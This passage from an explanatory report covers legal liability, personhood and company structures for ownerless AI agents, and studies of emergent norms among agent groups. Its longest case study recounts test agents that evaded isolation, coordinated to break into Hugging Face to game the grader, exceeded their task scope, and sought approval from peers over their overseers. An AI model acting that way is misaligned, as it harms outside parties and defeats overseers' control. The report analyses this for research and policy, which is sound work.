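With a shell company or a hostile state, a victim may know exactly who is responsible but be unable to collect any money. Courts can sometimes make the people behind a shell company pay its debts if those people used it to cheat others. If the agent's owner has died, the victim could in principle claim against the estate, but the executor might not know the agent exists and so could hardly switch it off.

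Long chains of agents mainly create a problem of evidence. Software can already record what each agent did and which tools it used, but Srinivasan (2026) argues that such records can't connect a harmful act to the responsible developer unless each agent also has a reliable identity. An investigator might learn that agent 4,012 deleted the files and still not know whose agent it was. The investigator would lack what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, the connection between an AI's act and a human.

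Modified models make it harder to assign liability. Someone may take a published model, retrain it and merge it with another developer's model, and a stranger may then use the result. Even when a victim can identify everyone involved, it may not be clear that any of them did anything wrong. Cowen and Pearson give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that thousands of people have set up on their own computers in much the same way. They ask whether luck alone should decide which of these users is liable. Luck already matters a lot in tort law, since two drivers can be equally careless and only one of them hits a pedestrian. The case is harder if every user was reasonably careful, because then nobody was negligent and the victim bears the loss unless some form of strict liability applies.

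### Dogs, wolves and strays

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI agents to dogs and their wild relatives. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the idea comes from medieval English law, which controlled dangerous dogs through their owners and tolerated foxes, while people hunted wolves. The three sort agents by how much harm they could do and whether anyone answers for them. The examples in the table are Weinstock's, from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*.

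| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock adds the stray dog, an agent that somebody once gave a task and then forgot about, and that is still running.

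The comparison usefully separates how dangerous an agent is from whether anyone owns it. A government can make the owner of a pit bull buy a muzzle, but a wolf has no owner, so the government has to keep it away from anything valuable. Weinstock suggests, for example, that a bank's website could turn away any agent without the digital equivalent of a dog collar.

But the comparison makes it easy to confuse an agent whose owner is unknown with one that has no owner. Somebody presumably set up the agent that spread the rumours, and if the programmer found out who it was, the agent would count as a Pomeranian instead of a fox. Harvard Magazine also describes the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned and ran those agents, so they were pit bulls by the framework's test.

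Gervais and Nay point out a more basic difference, which is that AI systems, unlike dogs, are engineered. Companies choose how to train a system and what it should aim for, so a court can consider the responsibility of the people who designed the agent as well as whoever was running it. That makes the owner's responsibility less central than it is with animals.

Under an old rule of property law, a hunter who catches a wild fox owns it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would apply a similar rule to AI systems that nobody can trace. He imagines an automated newsletter that keeps collecting articles, emailing subscribers and taking payments after all record of its owner is lost. If it ran on a computer that only one person used, that person would own it. If it ran in a large cloud company's data centre, it would belong to whoever first broke its encryption and took control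 of it. Fagan worries mainly about tax, because a business with no owner could avoid paying any and undercut its competitors.

People might compete to claim an agent that runs a profitable newsletter, but nobody would want one that had just emptied a thousand bank accounts. The law on wild animals would discourage them further, since a person who captures and keeps a wolf becomes strictly liable for any harm it does afterward. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay bounties when an agent costs more to take over than it is worth. A bounty would probably work only if the law also protected the finder from liability for harm the agent had already done.

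### Making the agent a legal person

If there is no owner to sue, the law could let people sue the agent. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?* reports that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter condemning the idea. An EU advisory body, the European Economic and Social Committee, objected that manufacturers would have less reason to be careful if their robots bore the liability. The European Commission later shelved the proposal.

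*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An AI agent could have a duty to compensate its victims, for example, without having a right to vote. Courts could then penalize the agent itself when no human owner was available. An AI Frontiers article informed by an expert workshop in August 2026 discusses another narrow form of personhood, in which AI systems could sue and be sued. It presents this as a future possibility with both benefits and disadvantages.

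Gervais and Nay consider personhood a crude tool. They think a court couldn't meaningfully fine an AI system or order it to stop, and the people who controlled it would have a new excuse. Rajagopalan similarly says that personhood alone would give a lawsuit a named defendant but no representative, assets or way to stop the activity.

How much this disagreement matters depends on what "personhood" includes. If it means that every agent has a fund to pay its victims and that the developer pays whatever the fund can't, it is very close to compulsory insurance. If the developer's liability is limited to the amount in the fund, the developer has an incentive to keep the fund small, as the European committee feared.

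#### A company with no people in it

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that an AI system can already get something close to personhood through company law. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business that can own property and make contracts. She is its only member, roughly the equivalent of a shareholder. She signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever an AI system decides, and then withdraws. The company remains, and no human owns or runs it.

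Other scholars dispute that this would work, partly because many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has gone too long without a member. Bayern's second version avoids this problem. The founder sets up two companies under the AI system's control, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both, so that each company still has a member but not a human one. Matthew Scherer, a critic of the first version, accepted that an AI system might effectively control an LLC. Gervais and Nay state that AI systems can lawfully operate LLCs in several US states without continuous human oversight.

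In both versions, the company is the legal person and the AI system only controls it. A victim could therefore sue the company, and a court could seize its bank account. But once the account was empty, there would be no director to question and no owner to pursue. Bayern's route can create the same problem as a shell company, except that there may be nobody behind it.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned about this in *Algorithmic Entities* (2017). He expected companies run by algorithms to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is the greatest advantage. A company's identity would also hide that the algorithm behind it wasn't human. He doubted that governments could prevent this, because American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can easily move to a state or country with looser rules.

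Idaho passed a law against legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah passed one in 2024, and Cowen and Pearson report that a handful of states have recently introduced similar bills. A ban on personhood alone would probably not stop Bayern's method, because the company is already a legal person and the AI system doesn't need to be one. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 comes closer, since it would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing a company. But to enforce it, the state would have to find out that an AI system was making the decisions, and LoPucki thought governments were bad at that.

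#### Milei, Harari and Argentina's bill

In June 2026 Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, announced a bill to create "non-human corporations" run by AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that no one could hold an AI agent accountable, because it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied that if an agent valued its survival or its resources, it would fear bankruptcy and confiscation.

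Milei is partly right, since his corporations could hold assets that a court could take. But his argument also requires the agent to lose something it cares about when the company loses its assets. Cowen and Pearson doubt that it would, because if the company went bankrupt, the agent could keep running elsewhere, perhaps with money it had moved beforehand.

Fear of bankruptcy is also a weak deterrent for a company with little to lose. Suppose an agent's company has $10,000, and the agent is considering a shortcut that would earn $5,000 but has a one in ten chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the company can lose at most $15,000, including the $5,000 from the shortcut. Its expected loss is therefore only $1,500, and the shortcut is still profitable. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Human owners of small companies have the same incentive,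 and capital requirements are one attempt to correct it.

The bill was much more cautious than the announcement. CNA reported on 3 July that an "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee it, and that the company would be liable for damage its AI systems caused. The bill also allows companies whose members vote with digital tokens, but those members would have to identify themselves. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that the most autonomous kind of company in the draft could have no shareholders at all, but would still need a human legal representative, and that a human promoter would have unlimited liability for its obligations when it was set up.

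In July 2026 the bill was still before Argentina's Congress. If it passed in that form, an Argentine court would still have a human to summon, as Indian courts do when an idol owns land. The bill therefore fits the historical pattern Rajagopalan describes better than it fits Milei's own account of it.

### An agent that registers itself

A technical proposal from July 2026 goes further than Argentina's bill, because it gives humans no role. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026) describes how an agent with no person or organisation behind it could register in its own name and earn money. The agent sends a signed statement about itself to a public online register, which replies with a demand for payment. Once the agent pays, the register records the statement permanently and issues a receipt. The agent then receives a share of the fee whenever someone else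 pays to look up its record.

The document is an internet-draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is one author's proposal, and neither the task force nor any government has adopted it. It expires on 8 January 2027, and its cover text says it should be cited only as "work in progress".

Morrison wrote it because of a gap he found in other drafts on how agents should prove their identity. One requires a person or organisation at the start of every chain of authority, while the rest don't define what happens without one. Engineers therefore face the same gap as lawyers.

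Morrison's proposal wouldn't help an agent's victims much. The register treats an agent as ownerless if one field in its credentials is empty, which shows only that nobody filled it in. A fraudster could leave the field blank and collect the agent's earnings. Morrison's safeguards mostly protect the register from agents that pay themselves to look up their own records. An operator could cut off a misbehaving agent's income from lookups, but the draft provides no money for anyone the agent has harmed. Morrison is working on an implementation, which is off by default.

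## Whether groups of AI agents form norms of their own

An AI agent can get rules from its training, its instructions or the threat of a lawsuit against its owner, all of which come from people. But agents also deal with one another, and a group of them can develop its own rules. In laboratory experiments, groups of agents have agreed on simple conventions that nobody designed for them. In July 2026, a much larger group developed working rules for a project that its operator had not approved. Those rules were much like the rules of human teams, except that agents enforced them, not people.

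A convention is an arbitrary pattern that people follow because others do, such as driving on the left. Unlike a norm, it can last without anyone criticising or punishing those who break it. Groups of agents can form conventions fairly easily, but it is harder to tell whether they also form norms.

### How a convention can arise without a designer

A group can settle on a convention if its members meet in pairs, remember what happened and do better when they match. Suppose that a large group has two names for the same object, and a share x of its members use the name "blip". In each round, everyone adopts whichever name most of their last three partners used. The share using "blip" in the next round is then:

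x³ + 3x²(1 − x)

Here x³ is the chance that all three partners used "blip", and 3x²(1 − x) is the chance that exactly two did. If 60% of the group uses "blip" at the start, the share rises to about 65%, then 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. This happens without anyone trying to bring the whole group into agreement or needing to know how large the group is. If the group starts evenly divided, chance will soon give one name a small lead, which then grows in the same way.

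### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used a "naming game" to test whether groups of language models form norms of their own. At each step, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Agents choosing at random would match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points per step.

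Each agent could see its last five games, including its partners' choices and its own score. Its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group, and it earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. The researchers shuffled the list of letters each time so that its order couldn't favour any one letter.

The standard group had 24 agents, all running on the same model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. At first several letters were about equally popular, then one quickly took over. Every group agreed on a letter by about the 15th round, except those using Llama 2, the oldest model, which took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly.

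Some letters became the norm more often than others, even when individual agents had no clear preference. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which could easily be chance. By their third game, the figure was about 56%. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this pushed whole groups towards M. Testing each agent separately would not have revealed the group's bias.

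Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn a settled convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough to do this. Among the AI agents, the required share ranged from 2%, or a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Groups running on Llama 3.1 that had settled on the letter they favoured less abandoned it without any committed agents.

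This matters for security because someone who controls a few agents might be able to change what a whole group does. But results vary so widely between models that testing one is little help in predicting how another will behave.

### Conventions and costly norms

The agents' agreement on a letter in the naming game is weak evidence that agents could form moral or legal norms. Once everyone else says M, even a completely selfish agent does best by saying M, but many moral and legal norms require people to give something up, as when they pay a tax they could evade.

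Suppose four agents play a different game, in which each has 10 points and can put them into a shared pot that the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all four contribute, each ends up with 20 points. But an agent that keeps its 10 points while the others contribute ends up with 25. A norm of contributing would therefore need a penalty of more than 5 points and somebody willing to impose it. In the naming game, a mismatch automatically penalizes both agents equally, so nobody has to enforce the norm.

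Ashery and colleagues asked the model to predict a player's next choice, then used the prediction as that player's move. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish predicting a convention from being influenced by it. They acknowledge that their agents met at random and all ran on the same model, and they suggest testing less arbitrary conventions, such as those about gender or race.

Cooperation can also depend on who the other player is. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners didn't know they were playing a bot. A rule that works between people may therefore not work between people and machines. Programs that interact repeatedly don't always reach agreement either.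 For example, automated editors on Wikipedia have had persistent conflicts with one another.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 and at first seemed to show agents creating a culture of their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Posts announced a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and appeared to propose a private language that people couldn't understand. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

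Li also reports findings that weaken these claims. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was unprotected and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

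Most of the agents registered on Moltbook never posted or commented. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 that did, roughly 12% of those registered at the time. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), Moltbook later claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 agents over the site's first two months.

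#### How much people prompted

Li tried to estimate how many of the active agents were acting without human prompting. Many ran on OpenClaw, the open-source agent program, which wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An unprompted agent should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while human prompts would disrupt the pattern. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give a value well above 1.

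Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classes 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The remaining 29.9% fell in between. Li also looked for the first account to post each of six popular themes, and compared how common each theme was before and after a 44-hour shutdown of the site.

| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown |
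|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5 times |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2 times |
| The phrase "my human" | Could not be classified | 3.9 times |
| A private language | Could not be classified | 1.6 times |

There is fairly good evidence that a person started Crustafarianism. The account that announced it posted irregularly, and the announcement, which said 63 "Prophet seats" remained, reads like a human joke. Li leaves open where the private-language posts came from.

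The percentages are less reliable than they look, because the timing of posts shows at most when a person stepped in. An owner can write an agent's opinions in advance and leave it to post them every four hours. An agent might also post irregularly because it found more to respond to on some days. Neither promotional language nor the characteristics of the accounts' owners support Li's timing classes, since neither had a significant connection with them.

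Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown, but interprets it in two conflicting ways. Li argues that human-influenced accounts came back first, because 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to autonomous agents coming back before people did. Every agent needed its owner to log it in again, so the order of return may mostly show which owners were paying attention.

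A drop in a theme's share of posts after the shutdown is also ambiguous. "My human" appeared in about 17% of posts before the shutdown and became almost four times less common afterward, but Li doesn't think individual owners had been prompting it. The phrase was in Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. The agents did have this habit of speech in common, but it came from the site's designers.

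#### Too little conversation for a convention

Even the agents that people left alone had few chances to form conventions, because conventions need repeated contact and most of these agents interacted only once. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks.

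Four accounts also wrote 32% of all comments. They posted nearly all of theirs on a single day, often within seconds of one another. Li first attributes the accounts to one human operator, but their comments vary enough that there may have been several.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found shallow, repetitive exchanges in the site's first three and a half days. It leaves open whether the agents were imitating human social life or just interacting in a different way. The agents' beliefs came largely from their owners. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people wrote the files that set each agent's personality, opinions and posting rules, though some left more to the agent than others. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents form norms independently of people. It is also a poor test of whether they could, because few agents dealt with the same partners for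 long.

### The July 2026 intrusion as a social event

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 interacted much more with one another. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated during their test, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a Redwood Research employee, describes how the group worked.

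Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. The episode began on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded this asked whether anyone had an idea. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon shared the aim of tricking the program they believed would mark their work.

#### Conventions and division of work

Some of the group's conventions spread much as the simple model predicts. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first, found the board too crowded and set up its own mailbox. Several hours later, a third agent saw another agent's mailbox and copied the idea. By 13 July, METR counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes. No agent could impose the practice, but each could see that it made messages easier to find.

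The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

Other rules dealt with conflict. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, post a "hold" to stop others from changing something, or veto a plan. In one case, a file belonging to agent B disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy, but under the team's rules only B was supposed to replace it. D looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, waited in case another agent vetoed the plan, and then uploaded its copy. B thanked D when it returned.

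The rules did not always work so well. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for anyone to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Some agents also ignored holds, and others complained. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding digital signatures to prove who they were. At least 19 published the keys needed to check these signatures, though one agent seems to have trusted a signed message without checking it.

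These complaints distinguish a norm from a mere convention. At least some agents treated breaking a hold as wrong and kept to the hold themselves when others didn't. METR's examples involve complaints and pressure rather than penalties, so the group seems to have had norms but enforced them only weakly.

#### Giving something up for the group

Unlike the players in the naming game, some agents made a real sacrifice. The group was trying to find out how the marking program worked, and some experiments could ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and asked them to volunteer. When one agent tried to delay, another told it to keep its commitment because the result would help hundreds. The first agent appears to have agreed, reasoning that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead.

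METR did not notice agents trying to free-ride by using the others' discoveries while working only on their own tasks. But volunteers often had less to lose than it might seem, because many were near the end of their runs or believed they had already lost their chance of passing. One agent with a very large budget left also agreed to an experiment after others pressed it to, reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

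#### Why agents joined the intrusion

Most agents seem to have joined the intrusion because they hoped it would help them pass the test. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier, which could give an agent several reasons, found that 97 wanted information about the marking program or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of the 100, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

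The agents often knew that the intrusion went beyond their task. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the intrusion anyway. One agent's justification for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

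Agents occasionally dropped a plan because another agent objected on ethical grounds. In a group that was breaking into other people's systems, one agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating someone outside the test, and the first agent dropped the plan.

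METR had too much material for people to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, though that model was also behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR worries that the model may have described the agents' conduct too charitably or made their coordination sound more impressive than it was. METR's conclusions about individual exchanges are therefore more reliable than its percentages.

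### Independent norms or human teamwork

One could see the intrusion as the work of a small society with norms independent of human ones. Nobody designed the agents' mailboxes or told them to respect holds. More importantly, the agents began to treat the group as an authority. When one gained access to an outside company's computing service, it noted that the board had posted no hold and concluded that it was free to look around. It no longer treated OpenAI's instructions, which limited it to the assigned task, as decisive. The agent that wanted to email a researcher also asked the group, rather than a person, for permission.

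But almost everything about how the group operated was familiar from software teams, which have owners for files, deadlines for objections and rules for what to do when a colleague is away. Language models are trained on a great deal of text by and about such teams. One researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though METR did not investigate how much this mattered. The group's purpose also came from its assignment, since its members were trying to pass OpenAI's test, though by means OpenAI had not allowed.

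This second account explains more of the evidence. The agents asked for consent, appealed to precedent and kept promises while breaking into a company's servers. A gang of burglars might similarly apply ordinary human norms of loyalty and teamwork to a crime, by posting a lookout, dividing the money fairly and condemning informers. The agents knew the norm against attacking outsiders and failed to apply it, but they did not replace it with an unfamiliar one.

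Yasseri and colleagues warn, however, that when machines behave like people, a different process may produce the behaviour. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion were copies of one model, which may be why they could understand each other's very short messages and may help explain why they cooperated so readily. Human volunteers rarely ruin their own chances for the sake of hundreds of strangers, but if a model tends to do so, many copies of it will do it at once.

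The intrusion therefore does more to weaken human direction than to show that agents have independent norms. An agent may have learned from people to ask before doing something risky, but people have little control if it asks other agents instead. It is as if a company's employees still sought approval for every expense, but only from one another.

A rule that lasted after the reason for it had gone would be stronger evidence of independent norms. METR found that agents arriving after 13 July rediscovered the board and began signing messages, so at least one convention may have outlived the agents that started it. METR did not study these later agents, because they fell outside the dates OpenAI had set for the investigation. It is unclear whether they signed messages because impersonation was still a problem or simply because earlier agents had done so.

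The group had little power to preserve itself. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the intrusion. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards.

### Designing institutions for agents

If agents will organise themselves anyway, people could try to set the rules for how they do it. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) begins with the July intrusion and argues that training each agent to behave well is not enough, because the same agents can produce good or bad results depending on who may give orders, what earns a reward and how the group deals with mistakes. He proposes seven principles, drawing on research into human institutions, including Elinor Ostrom's work on how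 communities manage shared resources. His main example is a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are AI agents.

| Principle | How it might work in the journal |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn credits when their agents review papers, and spend them to submit papers |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
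| Separate functions | One process checks whether a finding is sound, and another decides how much attention it deserves |
| Independent judgement | Reviewers have different operators and, where possible, different models |
| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for repeating experiments and finding errors |
| Human direction | People set the research goals, and agents choose how to pursue them |
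| Adaptation | People watch for unintended effects and revise the rules |

A majority vote is more reliable when the voters judge independently. Suppose five reviewers vote on a paper and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five run on one model and make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, so four of the reviewers add nothing. Agreement among hundreds of near-identical agents, as in the July intrusion, may likewise be no better evidence than one agent's judgement.

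Törnberg also names a serious obstacle. Human institutions rely heavily on reputation, because someone who cheats will have to deal with the same people again. An operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new name, so a bad reputation may do the agent little harm, and it may escape punishment.

To see how much this matters, suppose that an agent gains 5 points by cheating once, but then loses 2 points in every later round because others distrust it. If the chance that it keeps the same identity from one round to the next is p, its expected loss is:

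2p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.9, the expected loss is 18 points, so cheating is not worthwhile. If p falls to 0.5, the expected loss drops to only 2 points, and an agent gains a lot by cheating. The punishment is the same in both cases, but an agent that can easily change its name will mostly avoid it.

Törnberg proposes holding identifiable people or organisations responsible and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it used. A reviewer's bad work would then count against its operator, however many new agents the operator created. This would help with problems like Moltbook's, where one person could control hundreds of accounts. Like the legal remedies, it would fail if nobody could identify the operator.

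The July agents also shared their discoveries freely and did not seem to need credits to contribute, so they did not appear to have the free-riding problem that reciprocity is meant to solve. Their problem was that cooperation made the intrusion more effective. Free-riding may become more common when agents work for competing owners, but an institution for agents from one company might need to limit cooperation rather than encourage it. Törnberg recognises this danger when he distinguishes what a group can achieve from whether it stays within the purposes people have set. He also notes that openness can help agents coordinate without permission as well as help people hold them to account.

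Any such institution depends on agents staying inside it. OpenAI already had rules about scope and had tried to keep its agents apart, but the agents built an informal organisation that bypassed those restrictions. Törnberg accepts that informal practices can undermine formal rules, and that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for agents. He therefore proposes experiments that give groups of agents the same model, tasks and resources but different rules.

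He designed and runs a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, which puts five of the seven principles into practice. He presents it as an illustration rather than as evidence that the principles work. A useful first experiment might give two groups of agents some impossible tasks, and give only one group a trusted way to report them to a person. If the agents who could report the tasks still asked one another for permission to cheat, the lack of an approved alternative would not be enough to explain what happened in July.

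## When independence would become a practical concern for governments

An AI agent can cause serious trouble while several of the five ties still hold, so a government can't wait for all of them to fail. The government needs to know whether anyone can still stop the agent and whether anyone can pay for the harm it does.

### Signs that a tie has failed

| Tie | Sign that it has failed | Who could see it | Possible response |
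|---|---|---|---|
| Learned norms | The agent keeps breaking a rule after clear reminders, and changing the rule makes no difference | The developer, or outside testers with access to its records | Retrain or withdraw the model, or take away its tools |
| Human direction | Orders to stop have no effect, or nobody has given the agent an order for months | The owner, or a hosting company whose messages go unanswered | Revoke its passwords and suspend its accounts |
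| Money | The agent covers its costs from a wallet that no person controls | Payment companies and the firms it pays | Freeze the funds or refuse the payments |
| Physical supply | New copies appear faster than providers can close old ones | Cloud companies and security researchers who compare records | Close many accounts at once and fix the flaws that let copies spread |
| Legal responsibility | Investigators find no responsible person, or only one who can't pay | Victims, police and courts | Seize the agent's assets and compensate victims from a fund |

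Government officials would see few of these signs themselves. A cloud company might notice that a customer had stopped answering emails, and a payment company might notice that the same customer's money came from an unusual wallet, but neither would know what the other knew.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose a partial remedy in AI Frontiers: AI companies would regularly publish a "model deployment card" reporting how their models behaved in use, including attempts to escape and collusion between agents. The cards should be cheap to produce because companies already hold most of this information. But a company can't report on copies of an open-weight model that other people run on their own machines.

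### Which failures matter together

A self-funding agent with a known, solvent owner is much like an ordinary business. If the owner can shut it down and compensate anyone it harms, a government has little reason to care that the agent funds itself.

If an agent has copied itself to computers its owner doesn't control, she may be unable to stop it. But she can still pay damages, and the prospect of paying more gives her a good reason to help find the copies. If an agent has no owner and runs on a single cloud account, the cloud company can stop it in minutes, but the agent's victims can recover only whatever money it holds.

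Governments most clearly need new powers when nobody can readily stop an agent and nobody can compensate the people it harms. This is more likely if the agent funds itself, because many forgotten agents would otherwise shut down when their bills went unpaid, without anyone having to find them. Finding such an agent would be less urgent if it had learned good norms, but it would have no owner to notice if its behaviour changed.

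### Two cases

*Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, published in Undark by Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care doctor at Johns Hopkins, describes an AI agent that attacked a programmer's reputation. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, had rejected code that the agent submitted. The agent then researched him and published a blog post portraying the decision as prejudiced. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight.

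The agent broke a norm, but one breach doesn't show that norms had no influence on it. Humans gave it little direction. Nothing in Schiavi's account suggests that it could pay its own running costs or keep running if its owner tried to switch it off. The clearest failure was in legal responsibility, because someone was responsible for the agent but Shambaugh didn't know who. He needed a way to identify the owner, and a government would have gained nothing by treating the agent as an escaped machine.

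Schiavi would require every agent to have a publicly named "human-of-record", who sets limits on what the agent may do, can stop it at any time, and answers for it even if it exceeds those limits. This would have helped Shambaugh if the owner had complied.

For a harder case, suppose a man sets up an agent to translate product manuals. It earns $400 a week, spends $300, and keeps the difference in a cryptocurrency wallet whose key only the agent's program holds. He dies, leaving only debts, and his executor doesn't know the agent exists. Thirteen weeks later, the agent mistranslates a safety warning for an electric heater, and a customer suffers burns and claims $200,000.

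The agent was trying to do honest work, so its learned norms may be sound. But nobody directs it, it no longer needs anyone's money, and its owner, the only person who could have been held responsible for it, is dead. People can now control it only through its physical supply. The cloud company can close the account that afternoon, but the customer will recover almost nothing because the agent has saved only $1,300 since its owner's death.

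If the agent had also rented machines from three other companies, closing one account would not stop it. The customer would be just as badly off as before, but the authorities would have to find every copy of the agent.

### What official rules count as loss of control

Official definitions would cover the translation agent only after it spread, if at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because the definition limits the term to potential catastrophes, and bases its response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". An agent that a cloud company can switch off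 in an afternoon does not meet this definition.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so losing any one of these abilities would seem to be enough. But the chapter doesn't specify which humans. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't shut down other people's copies, though the people running them can.

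CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers following the code must always assess loss of control, along with three other risks. The code lists self-replication and the evasion of human oversight among the abilities that could contribute to such risks. It also lists "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have, so the assessment covers learned norms as well as control.

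Both definitions are about control, so they do not cover the harm in the original translation case, where people could easily stop the agent but nobody could pay the victim. A government that relied on these definitions alone would have no reason to act until the agent became hard to stop. It would need a separate test for accountability, such as whether investigators could find, within a set time, a person who is responsible for the agent and able to pay.

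The definitions also leave open how control is lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. A rule that applied only when an AI system rebelled would cover neither case.

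### Replication in company rules

The EU code doesn't specify how good at replication a model must be before its developer has to act. Companies that sign the code set their own risk tiers and criteria for what is acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to check such decisions before a company releases a model. Several companies make "if-then commitments" to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, so the choice of abilities determines when those safeguards apply.

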